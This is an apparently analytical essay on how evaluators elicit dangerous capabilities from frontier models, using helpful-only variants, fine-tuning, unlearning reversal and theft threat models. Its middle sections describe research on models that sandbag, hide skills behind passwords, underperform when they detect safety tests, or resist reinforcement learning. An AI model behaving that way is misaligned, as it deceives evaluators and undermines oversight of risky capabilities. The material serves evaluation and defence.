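Experts who used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found errors of scale, doses that turned out to be guesses, and the same design repeated however they phrased the request. Anthropic suspects that these faults are somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one. Weak ideas and poor judgment are among its reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so some of the evidence for that decision comes from a version that may be less capable than the released one. Anthropic responds that the same faults are easy to see in the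 released version, and that the problem lowers its confidence only modestly.

Testing a variant without refusal training could also make the released model look more dangerous than it is, because refusal training may reduce a model's abilities. Bowen and colleagues allow for this when they define a pre-mitigation model as having "similar or greater" capabilities.

A helpful-only model might also behave differently when nobody is asking for anything harmful. Anthropic ran an automated audit of about 1,450 investigations on each version of Mythos 5 and found few such changes. The helpful-only version mostly kept the released model's very low rate of taking misaligned actions on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. It would say that an AI should not help with misuse, and then help. However, the audit was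 lightweight and did not include interactive environments.

### Checkpoints and base models

An early checkpoint is a poor guide to the full capabilities of a finished model, but it is more useful for studying how a model changes during training. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model and bases its risk decisions on the trend as well as on the release candidates. It found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training, which testing only the final weights could not have revealed. Checkpoints can also help evaluators look for sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of one such check, which drew 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot.

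Evaluators who test before release often have to test a checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a good deal during the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, so the released model may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

A base model has had no separate round of refusal training, but it may still contain safeguards from pretraining. It is also awkward to test. An evaluator has to prompt it with worked examples to get answers, or train it to follow instructions, and a low score may only reflect poor prompting or training.

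### When the safeguard is missing knowledge

A developer can also make a model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it, whether by filtering the training data, trying to erase a subject afterwards (called unlearning), or leaving out specialised practice. According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. Quartz (2026) reports that the company deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5. Opus 5 still found software flaws in 79.4% of one set of tests, against 80% for Mythos 5, but it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

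A helpful-only version of Opus 5 would have had no more cyber training than the public version. Removing refusals can only reveal capabilities the model already has. If a model's pretraining data was filtered, a literally "unmitigated" version would require a second pretraining run on the unfiltered data, and no frontier developer is likely to pay for that just to supply a test.

Research on smaller models suggests that developers seldom need a second pretraining run to make a version with the filtered knowledge restored. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data that excluded text about biological threats. These filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, while defences added after pretraining failed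 more than ten times sooner. Training on 300 million tokens is a lot for an evaluator visiting for a few days but very little compared with pretraining, so a developer could make a restored version by continuing to train the finished model on the documents it had filtered out. It is uncertain whether this would restore everything that ordinary pretraining teaches, especially in models far larger than those in the study.

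The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An evaluator can test for this weakness without changing the weights, by giving the model the relevant papers or a search tool.

Unlearning has proved much easier to reverse. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A developer who unlearns a subject late in training probably has a copy of the model from just before the unlearning. An evaluator should ask for both that copy and a version without refusals, since testing only one could give a misleadingly low score.

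A newer method would give the developer both versions from one training run. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into a reserved part of its weights, which they could then delete. In one experiment, they removed biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the subject took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method. If this works at the scale of commercial models, the unmitigated version will be the copy from before the deletion.

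When a developer has filtered dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, the filtered model is, for now, usually the right one to test, provided that the evaluator can also try to put the knowledge back. Someone who stole the model would have to do the same, whereas a thief who stole a model that was only trained to refuse would get the abilities its refusals hide. Training a second model without the filter would mainly show how well the filter worked, which the developer can study more cheaply in small models.

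None of this works if evaluators don't know that a filter exists. They will attribute a low score to weak ability or poor prompting, and won't think to supply the missing documents. Charnock and colleagues list excluded topics and sources as the least a developer might disclose about its training data. A fuller disclosure would estimate how much dual-use material (useful for both harmless and harmful work) got past the filter. The fullest would describe the whole filtering process and let evaluators run controlled searches of the data.

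### Checking the version that arrives

When counting refusals, an evaluator should use requests from the same field and of the same severity as the real test. A general set can go wrong, as Llama 3.3 shows. Reading the model's reasoning, where the developer allows it, also helps. Both half-hearted attempts at evading DNA screening ended in an answer, so a count of refusals would have missed them.

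Evaluators can look for damage by giving the released model and the variant the same harmless tasks. Both 70B Llama models scored 86% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, before and after losing their refusals. Agreement like this rules out serious damage but not moderate damage. If two versions each answer 400 questions in independent runs and each gets about 64% right, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 400), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of six points. Comparing the two versions question by question would reduce the uncertainty.

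The choice of tasks probably matters more than the number of questions. Short multiple-choice tests would not have caught the faults that experts noticed in the helpful-only Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already has better tests, which involve designing RNA sequences and predicting how virus shells assemble. These are long, close to the field of concern, and harmless enough that the released models do them without refusing. Running the helpful-only version on them as well would do much to measure the gap that Anthropic could only estimate for Mythos 5.

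An evaluator can't reliably determine by testing whether a safeguard is quietly weakening answers or which checkpoint the weights came from, so the developer has to vouch for these facts, preferably in writing. Charnock and colleagues mention a partial precedent, in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A similar statement about the model could name the checkpoint, list every safeguard that is on or off, explain how the developer removed the refusals, and disclose any filtering or unlearning. The evaluator would still be relying on the developer's word, but would have a signed document to point to if the statement later turned out to be false.

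## What fine-tuning reveals that prompting misses

An evaluator can have the right version of a model, check that it no longer refuses, and still underestimate what it can do, because the model may have a skill that none of the evaluator's prompts bring out. A small amount of fine-tuning sometimes reveals that skill.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability, which means responding well across a representative set of inputs, and possessing it, which means that some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary would not be a reasonable way to show that a model can translate French. If an evaluator doesn't know which prompt works, the capability is hidden from that evaluator. This can happen unintentionally, as when some models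 gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Nobody can try every prompt, so failing to find one that works is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Fine-tuning avoids the search by changing the weights, so that the model gives better answers to ordinary prompts. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that much of this training only changes how often a model does things it could already do. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for good answers and pays a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. For any two answers *a* and *b*, the ideal result of such training is

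log [*q*(*a*) / *q*(*b*)] = log [*p*(*a*) / *p*(*b*)] + [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)] / β

where *p* is an answer's probability before training, *q* is its probability afterwards, *R* is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model produces a working answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing one. To make half of all answers work, reinforcement learning has to multiply the odds by 999, which takes a reward advantage of β ln 999, or about 6.9β. If working answers came up once in a trillion tries, the required advantage would be 27.6β, only four times as much. But in practice the training would fail, because the model learns from the answers it tries and would never try a working one. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the evaluator supplies the answer to imitate.

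### Three effects in one score

A higher score after fine-tuning can have three causes, and each leads to a different conclusion about the model:

- The training removed refusals. A helpful-only model would have shown the same ability without it.
- The training drew out a latent skill. The earlier score was too low.
- The training taught a new skill. The earlier score was right about the model as supplied, and the new one describes what somebody with the same data and computing power could turn it into.

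Refusals are the easiest to rule out. The evaluator can start from a helpful-only model or check whether the gain is confined to questions the model used to refuse.

Li and Liu would separate the other two causes by looking at what the model could do before the training. They call the behaviours a model can produce within a realistic budget its "accessible support". If the model produces a working answer at least once in several hundred attempts before the training, the training probably made an existing behaviour more common. If it never does, the training may have created a new one. The type of training doesn't show which happened, because reinforcement learning can merely amplify existing behaviour, and supervised fine-tuning can teach new behaviour if the demonstrations come from a stronger source.

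Repeated sampling is a poor test for sandbagging because a model that systematically avoids good answers may never show a skill it has. A better control is to give the same training to a comparable model that isn't sandbagging and measure how much it improves.

The amount of data also provides evidence. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden skill and a missing one can start at the same score and end at the same score. They propose measuring how much usable information the model absorbed on the way:

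EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on training example *i*, in bits, just before it trains on that example, and *L* is its average error on new examples after training.

For example, a model that guesses on four-option questions has an error of 2 bits per question. If its first training example brings the error down to 0.1 and it stays there for the other 99, the total error above that final level is 1.9 bits. If the error instead falls steadily to 0.1 over all 100 examples, the total is about 95 bits. Both models finish equally accurate, but the second absorbed fifty times as much from the data, which suggests it was learning the skill. Their paper sets out the theory, illustrates it with toy models, and refers to a companion paper for the experiments. Learning the answer format can also cause a quick early drop in error, so an evaluator would have to allow for this.

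### Password-locked models

To measure how well fine-tuning recovers hidden skills, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the models' performance with the password as a ceiling for comparison.

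The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights on 3,837 coding problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 problems that involved explaining faults in code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a full worked solution gives the model much more to learn from than a single letter does.

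The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the team fine-tuned the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it outperformed that model but often remained well short of its real ability, however many answers the team used. The team notes that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations and a reward for correct answers, recovered most of the skill in coding and code critique. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model so bad that there were few correct answers to reward.

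A lock that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo by fine-tuning. The team tested this with tiny models that had learned the lock from the start of their training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods on password-locked models and a tougher kind, circuit-broken models, in which extra training disrupts the internal activations that the skill depends on. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Hofstätter's team therefore recommended fine-tuning to evaluators.

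### Testing without knowing which models are locked

In these studies the researchers knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise, in which the UK's AISI and its partners gave testers five unfamiliar models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could make them look suspicious.

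In the first phase, the testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, and correctly classified one of the five models. In the second, they had 80 person-hours and permission to train, and got two right. That is still a poor result, but it understates how well the training worked. For each model and test, the testers fine-tuned on one correct transcript from a stronger model. This raised Cedar's performance above the level that the password unlocked. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles that required tools, and the testers ran out of time to set up training for those. When the researchers ran that training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

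The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain came from something other than removing the sandbagging. Honest models improved too, in one case by 10 points. On tic-tac-toe, most models went from mediocre to nearly perfect after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could copy the winning game. The demonstration taught them a new skill that would be useless against any other opponent.

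Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That is often enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because the higher score is the relevant one whether or not the model was sandbagging. To accuse a model or its developer of hiding something, the evaluator needs the honest model for comparison.

Training the models to stop refusing did not help. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most tests fell as well, so a helpful-only version would probably not have exposed either sandbagger. Earlier studies, including Hofstätter's, had recovered hidden skills this way. Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies used training examples much closer to the tests.

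### When a model resists reinforcement learning

Evaluators can't always get good demonstrations, especially for skills beyond those of human experts. If they can still recognise a good result, for instance because a program runs or an exploit works, they can use reinforcement learning. But this gives the model some control over its own training, because it generates the attempts that the training rewards.

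In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) used a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all the attempts are equally bad, there is nothing to reinforce. To test whether a model could exploit this, they trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to underperform in various ways, and then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning.

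The result depended on how the model underperformed. One version deliberately gave wrong answers on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25%, which is chance, to over 50%. Another version always picked the shortest option, and reinforcement learning didn't improve its accuracy. The shortest option is the same on every attempt at a question, so the rewards presumably varied too little for the model to learn from them.

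A third version was meant to underperform only when it detected a safety test. It normally passed about 65% of coding tests, but only about 20% when the code mentioned Inspect, the testing software that AISI developed. The strongly trained form of this model stayed near its low score after reinforcement learning. In a similar biology experiment with a search tool, reinforcement learning made the model worse at answering the questions, even though it rewarded correct answers.

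Supervised fine-tuning undid all this quickly. In the biology experiment, it restored the model's accuracy within 10 training steps. In coding, it took about 100 steps for the strongly trained model, using a smaller model's demonstrations, which the team had filtered for quality. This is encouraging for evaluators, because filtered answers from a weaker model may be enough when nobody can write better ones. But the smaller model could already solve many of the coding problems. A weaker model couldn't demonstrate a skill that only the newest model has, which is when an evaluator would most need reinforcement learning to work.

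The experiments show that a model can resist after researchers have trained it to, but not that models do so on their own. The researchers also gave current frontier models information about their supposed training. Some of these models reasoned explicitly about holding back, and did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the prompt supplied it. The deliberately trained models were fairly easy to detect, because another AI model could distinguish them from models that were simply weak by reading their answers.

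### Skills that a developer tried to remove

Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model. To compare it with prompting, Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, and saved 65 versions at different stages. They tested each version against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with its weights or activations. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the original model and four of the methods.

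| Version | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An evaluator who could only prompt the rerouted model would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of hazardous biology, because it answered questions about it almost no better than chance. TAR held up best, but it damaged the model so much that the model's writing was often not fluent.

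The better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then tried its own prompt attack, which most of the research team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning is therefore useful even to an evaluator who worries only about prompts, because it gives a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve.

The training used at most 128 examples, which were biology papers rather than test questions. Of the four unlearned models in the table, three stayed below the original 70% and the fourth ended no more than a point above it. Both facts suggest that the training recovered old knowledge and taught little that was new.

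Nobody had suppressed anything in the original model, shown in the table's first row, so fine-tuning had nothing hidden to recover. Tampering added one point, while the best prompt attack added five.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI found something similar in a much more capable model. In August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers would have.

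The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and let it browse the web. The largest gain came on a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. It remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that skill. The team attributes most of the overall improvement in biology to the lack of refusals and the browsing tool. An evaluator could therefore have obtained much of the same result from a helpful-only model with a browser.

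For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder, professional ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither it nor any other model they tried solved anything without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed next steps added at most four points.

The team's explanation is convincing. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks with tools, so a few hundred more puzzles could not add much.

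The fine-tuned model was still behind OpenAI's o3 on nearly everything. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The team lists reasons why its result might be too low, including small training sets, simple scaffolds, and the absence of biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

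The experiments suggest that fine-tuning makes a large difference when a lock, unlearning or refusals are suppressing a skill, but only a small one when nothing is suppressing it and the developer has already trained the model hard on the same kind of task. An evaluator usually can't tell in advance which case applies. Even a small gain is useful evidence that the earlier score was about right, though it isn't proof, because the fine-tuning may have been done poorly.

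### Editing activations instead

Two recent studies recovered hidden skills without changing the weights. In one, Le and colleagues compared a model's activations when it performed well with those when it underperformed, and found that a password lock works much like a switch. Setting the activations to their good-performance value recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven models of up to 32 billion weights, which matched fine-tuning. Hofstätter's team had found that editing activations didn't work, but Le and colleagues recovered 99% and 94% on two of that team's locked models, and 44% on a third. They say the earlier method didn't move the activations far enough to flip the switch.

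In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different places in a text. They tested this on four models instructed to underperform. In all 16 comparisons, switching off the selected heads recovered more hidden ability than switching off random heads. When the models were answering honestly, it lowered their scores by at most 1.25 points.

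For now, fine-tuning is more dependable than these two methods, though they take little compute. Both start by comparing the same model at its best and at its worst. A researcher who has the password can do that easily, but an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may have no example of the model at its best, or no way to know that an apparently honest answer is one. Le and colleagues' method also failed on circuit-broken models, which disrupt their activations afresh each time they run. Che and colleagues attacked the technique behind those models, representation rerouting, as one of several unlearning methods, and tampering brought the score back up from 26% to 66%.

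### Which kind of fine-tuning to ask for

"Fine-tuning access" covers at least five different rights, which vary a good deal in what an evaluator can do with them.

| Right | What it permits | Main weakness | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on screened data | Training on examples that pass the developer's content filter | The filter may remove the examples closest to the test | From one worked answer to a few hundred |
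| Supervised fine-tuning on unscreened data | Training on the dangerous task itself | Needs good demonstrations | Subject experts to write or check the answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Training on tasks that the evaluator can grade but not demonstrate | The model may never try a good answer, or may avoid one | A reliable grader, thousands of attempts, specialist engineers |
| Custom training objective | Changing what the training rewards or penalises | Little evidence yet that evaluators gain much | Researchers to design it and the developer's engineers to support it |
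| Direct weight access | Any change to the weights or activations | The developer loses control of the weights | Hardware to run the model, strong security |

Developers screen fine-tuning data because others could misuse the same interface, but screening can block the training an evaluator needs. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a model is underperforming on a test of hazardous biology. The training that worked most reliably for Taylor and colleagues used a correct answer from the test, which a filter against hazardous biology would reject.

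Harmless data from a related field is sometimes enough to recover a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on one subject often unlocked others they had locked in the same way. Le and colleagues used school science questions to work out edits to a model's activations, and the same edits recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. Taylor and colleagues got mixed results. Their model Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, improved on most of them after training on just one. Oak, which underperformed on only one test, hardly improved on it after training on anything else. A model that hides only its most dangerous skill would be more like Oak, so an evaluator with only harmless data could miss that skill.

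An evaluator with the right to fine-tune on unscreened data can also do some of what reinforcement learning does. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, called expert iteration, the model attempts many problems, the evaluator keeps the best answers, and the model trains on those. This requires only sampling, grading and supervised fine-tuning. Fifty rounds of 640 attempts produce 32,000 answers to grade, which is manageable for short programs that a computer can check, but probably not for long agent tasks or for biology answers that an expert has to read. Full reinforcement learning is more flexible, but the evaluator has to depend on the developer's training system or build one that can handle a frontier model.

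A custom objective could help when a model resists training. Developers sometimes add a bonus for varied attempts during reinforcement learning, and an evaluator might use a larger one to push a model out of a fixed strategy, such as always choosing the shortest option. Jang and colleagues got faster recovery by comparing more attempts at a time, but not from the model that always chose the shortest option.

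Few evaluators need to hold the weights. All the experiments described here, including the edits to activations, could in principle run under the "de facto white-box" arrangement, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rank just short of full access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. But the developer has to build and supervise the system, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with both the time and the experience to do it.

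For most capability tests, evaluators should first ask for the right to do supervised fine-tuning on unscreened data. It has the best evidence, and it requires the least from the developer of any right that lets evaluators train on the dangerous task itself. Reinforcement learning is worth adding when nobody can write good demonstrations. The case for both is strongest for models whose capabilities the developer has suppressed, through unlearning or other means, and for any model that might be sandbagging. It is weaker for a helpful-only model that attempts every task and that the developer has already trained heavily in the field, although evaluators have to take the developer's word about that training.

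The right to fine-tune is of little use without time. Taylor and colleagues had 80 person-hours, about a week's work for two people, and had prepared most of their methods in advance. They had time to train on question-and-answer tests, but not on tests with tools, including the one where Oak was hiding its ability. Agent tests like these are now central to judging cyber risk, so an evaluator who gets fine-tuning access for a week will probably face the same problem.

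## Which attacker the test should stand in for

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible because anyone would soon be able to download the weights and try the same thing. Most of the leading models are closed, and their users normally can't retrain them. An evaluator who fine-tunes a closed model therefore measures a real risk only if someone else could get the chance to train it.

### How somebody could retrain a closed model

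Customers can fine-tune a model if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. They upload examples, and the developer trains a private copy that stays on the developer's servers. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might not pass their tests if untrusted users could fine-tune the model without moderation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to vary access by customer, including access to fine-tuning, and enabling fine-tuning for an existing model can trigger new tests. An evaluator can check the developer's product pages to see whether it offers fine-tuning.

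Thieves are harder to rule out. They leave behind every safeguard outside the weights, and can then train the refusals away. (An evaluator who holds a copy gives thieves a second target, which is one of the developers' main objections to sharing weights.)

An insider can misuse a model without stealing it. Staff may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the product, and some can alter the model itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research guard against their own most privileged employees, including the chief executive.

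The developer might also release the weights later, but this is a weak reason to fine-tune the model now. The developer can run the test when it decides on the release, as OpenAI's framework provides, but must do so before releasing the weights.

Finally, a rival could release an equally capable model with open weights. Fine-tuning the closed model would give some idea of what people will do with the open one. That could help a government prepare, but the forecast would be about a different model, trained on different data. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that evaluations can reliably predict what future models will be able to do. A rival's release could also lead the closed model's developer to loosen its own safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly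 dangerous model with weaker protections. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### How likely theft is

The standard reference on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the think tank RAND published in 2024. It sorts attackers into five groups and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5, at which a developer could probably keep that group out. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, which RAND describes as roughly ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 is meant to stop those agencies' top-priority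 operations, with up to $1 billion.

These levels describe what attackers could do if they tried, not how likely anyone is to try in a given year. No public estimate of that likelihood deserves much trust. In December 2024, Barnett and Thiergart reported an expert view that determined states could steal frontier models' weights, and a suggestion that some might already have done so.

Developers have tightened security since then. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the company's current policy, reports that Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks in April 2026 to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. In August, OpenAI announced stronger encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models. Ordinary criminals would probably now find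 it difficult to steal weights from the best-defended companies, but theft by a state that makes it a priority remains a serious possibility.

### Three attackers and what each test needs

The table lists three attackers and the rough requirements for a test that stands in for each. The sums are estimates of what each attacker could spend on getting dangerous help out of the model, excluding the cost of stealing it.

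| | Lone user | Funded criminal group | State with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Refusals and classifiers, to imitate a successful jailbreak | The same, plus account limits | All of them, with any filtered knowledge restored |
| Fine-tuning | Only what the developer sells | Supervised, on unscreened data; some reinforcement learning if the group could get the weights | Any kind, including further pretraining |
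| Compute | Up to a few thousand dollars | Up to about $1 million | Tens of millions of dollars or more |
| Time | A few weeks | Several person-years | Years, with a large staff |

A lone user has an account, some patience and perhaps a science degree. Without a fine-tuning service, this user needs a jailbreak, and will probably fail to find one. But there are a great many users. If 10,000 people try independently, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a jailbreak that works on everything, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

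1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

and that person can post it online. A tester standing in for lone users should therefore assume that the jailbreak exists and start with a helpful-only model. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in 2025. It argued that the danger from amateurs making known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

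The tester doesn't need much fine-tuning for this, beyond whatever the developer used to remove the refusals. Who uses the model matters more, because an expert will get more out of it than a novice will. Novices can copy good prompts from each other, though, so the test shouldn't limit them to their own first ideas.

A criminal group without the weights is in much the same position, but has far more labour. Ten people working for three months put in about 4,800 hours, sixty times what the testers had in the second phase of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise. The group can build good scaffolds, open many accounts and try to disguise dangerous training data as harmless. With the weights, it could also fine-tune freely. Anthropic used a "moderately resourced group" as its yardstick in 2025, and allowed for techniques that don't require confidential information or large amounts of custom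 infrastructure. Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples easily fits that description, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning probably does too.

Whether a test should include fine-tuning depends on the developer's security. If it meets SL3, a criminal group probably can't get the weights, and the main reason left to fine-tune is to account for future jailbreaks, which Che and colleagues' results suggest it can do. Below SL3, the group could get the weights and fine-tune the model itself, so the test imitates that attack.

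No outside tester can fully imitate a state that has the weights. Such a state could run reinforcement learning at scale, continue pretraining on documents the developer had filtered out, and use classified data. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may not match a state's abilities, and that secrecy makes it hard to know how large the gap is. Government testers such as AISI are probably best placed to guess its size.

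The thief also keeps the weights and can try again as methods improve. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in one cyber benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them within several attempts. A developer that learns of such an improvement can change or withdraw a hosted model, but not a stolen copy.

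On the other hand, a state may have little use for the model because it has its own weapons experts and hackers. A model that helps a novice make a known chemical weapon would teach them nothing. Barnett and Thiergart accept that well-resourced attackers might find it easier to pursue their goals directly, unless the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks much cheaper by automating them. The tests that matter for a state are therefore the hardest ones, on new kinds of weapons and automated cyberattacks. A state might want to steal GPT-6 Astra, for example. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

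### What the developers' frameworks assume

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR lists full elicitation among the elements that developers' safety policies share. The policies differ in whose efforts they expect testers to match and in what they assume about theft.

OpenAI has the clearest rule. Under version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, testers aim to measure "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". They use the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They should adapt this to the access an attacker would have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". For a closed model, the rule therefore requires no fine-tuning beyond what is needed to remove refusals. OpenAI addresses theft of the weights through security controls, which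 it lists in detail, but it does not name the attackers they should stop.

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, repeats this and adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. The rules may soon change. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first signs of Astra's cyber abilities, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise its framework.

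Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic told testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 it replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. In the May 2025 version it wrote, "We should assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities". Testers therefore had to use models without harmlessness training, carry out at least basic fine-tuning, and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from further fine-tuning. Anthropic also left some margin in case somebody stole the model, or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products, in the months after the test.

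Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July, contains no rule on elicitation or fine-tuning. Instead, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that particular groups of people won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. The groups range from individuals and small teams to users backed by top-tier states. This recommendation covers theft more fully than the old rule did, but it doesn't specify what a test has to include. Anthropic's system cards show that it still tests helpful-only models, but the policy no longer requires this. GovAI worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

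The old rules didn't guarantee good tests either. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public history of the policy that some tests under the first version didn't use techniques as basic as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also considers the unprotected model, defining its critical levels by the harm a model could do without additional mitigations. For theft, security level SL2+ covers attackers more capable than opportunistic hackers, but not states.

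Anthropic's position on states is less clear. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. For its own such models, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing standard, ASL-3. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in 2025 to cover criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not state programmes that target the company specifically or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

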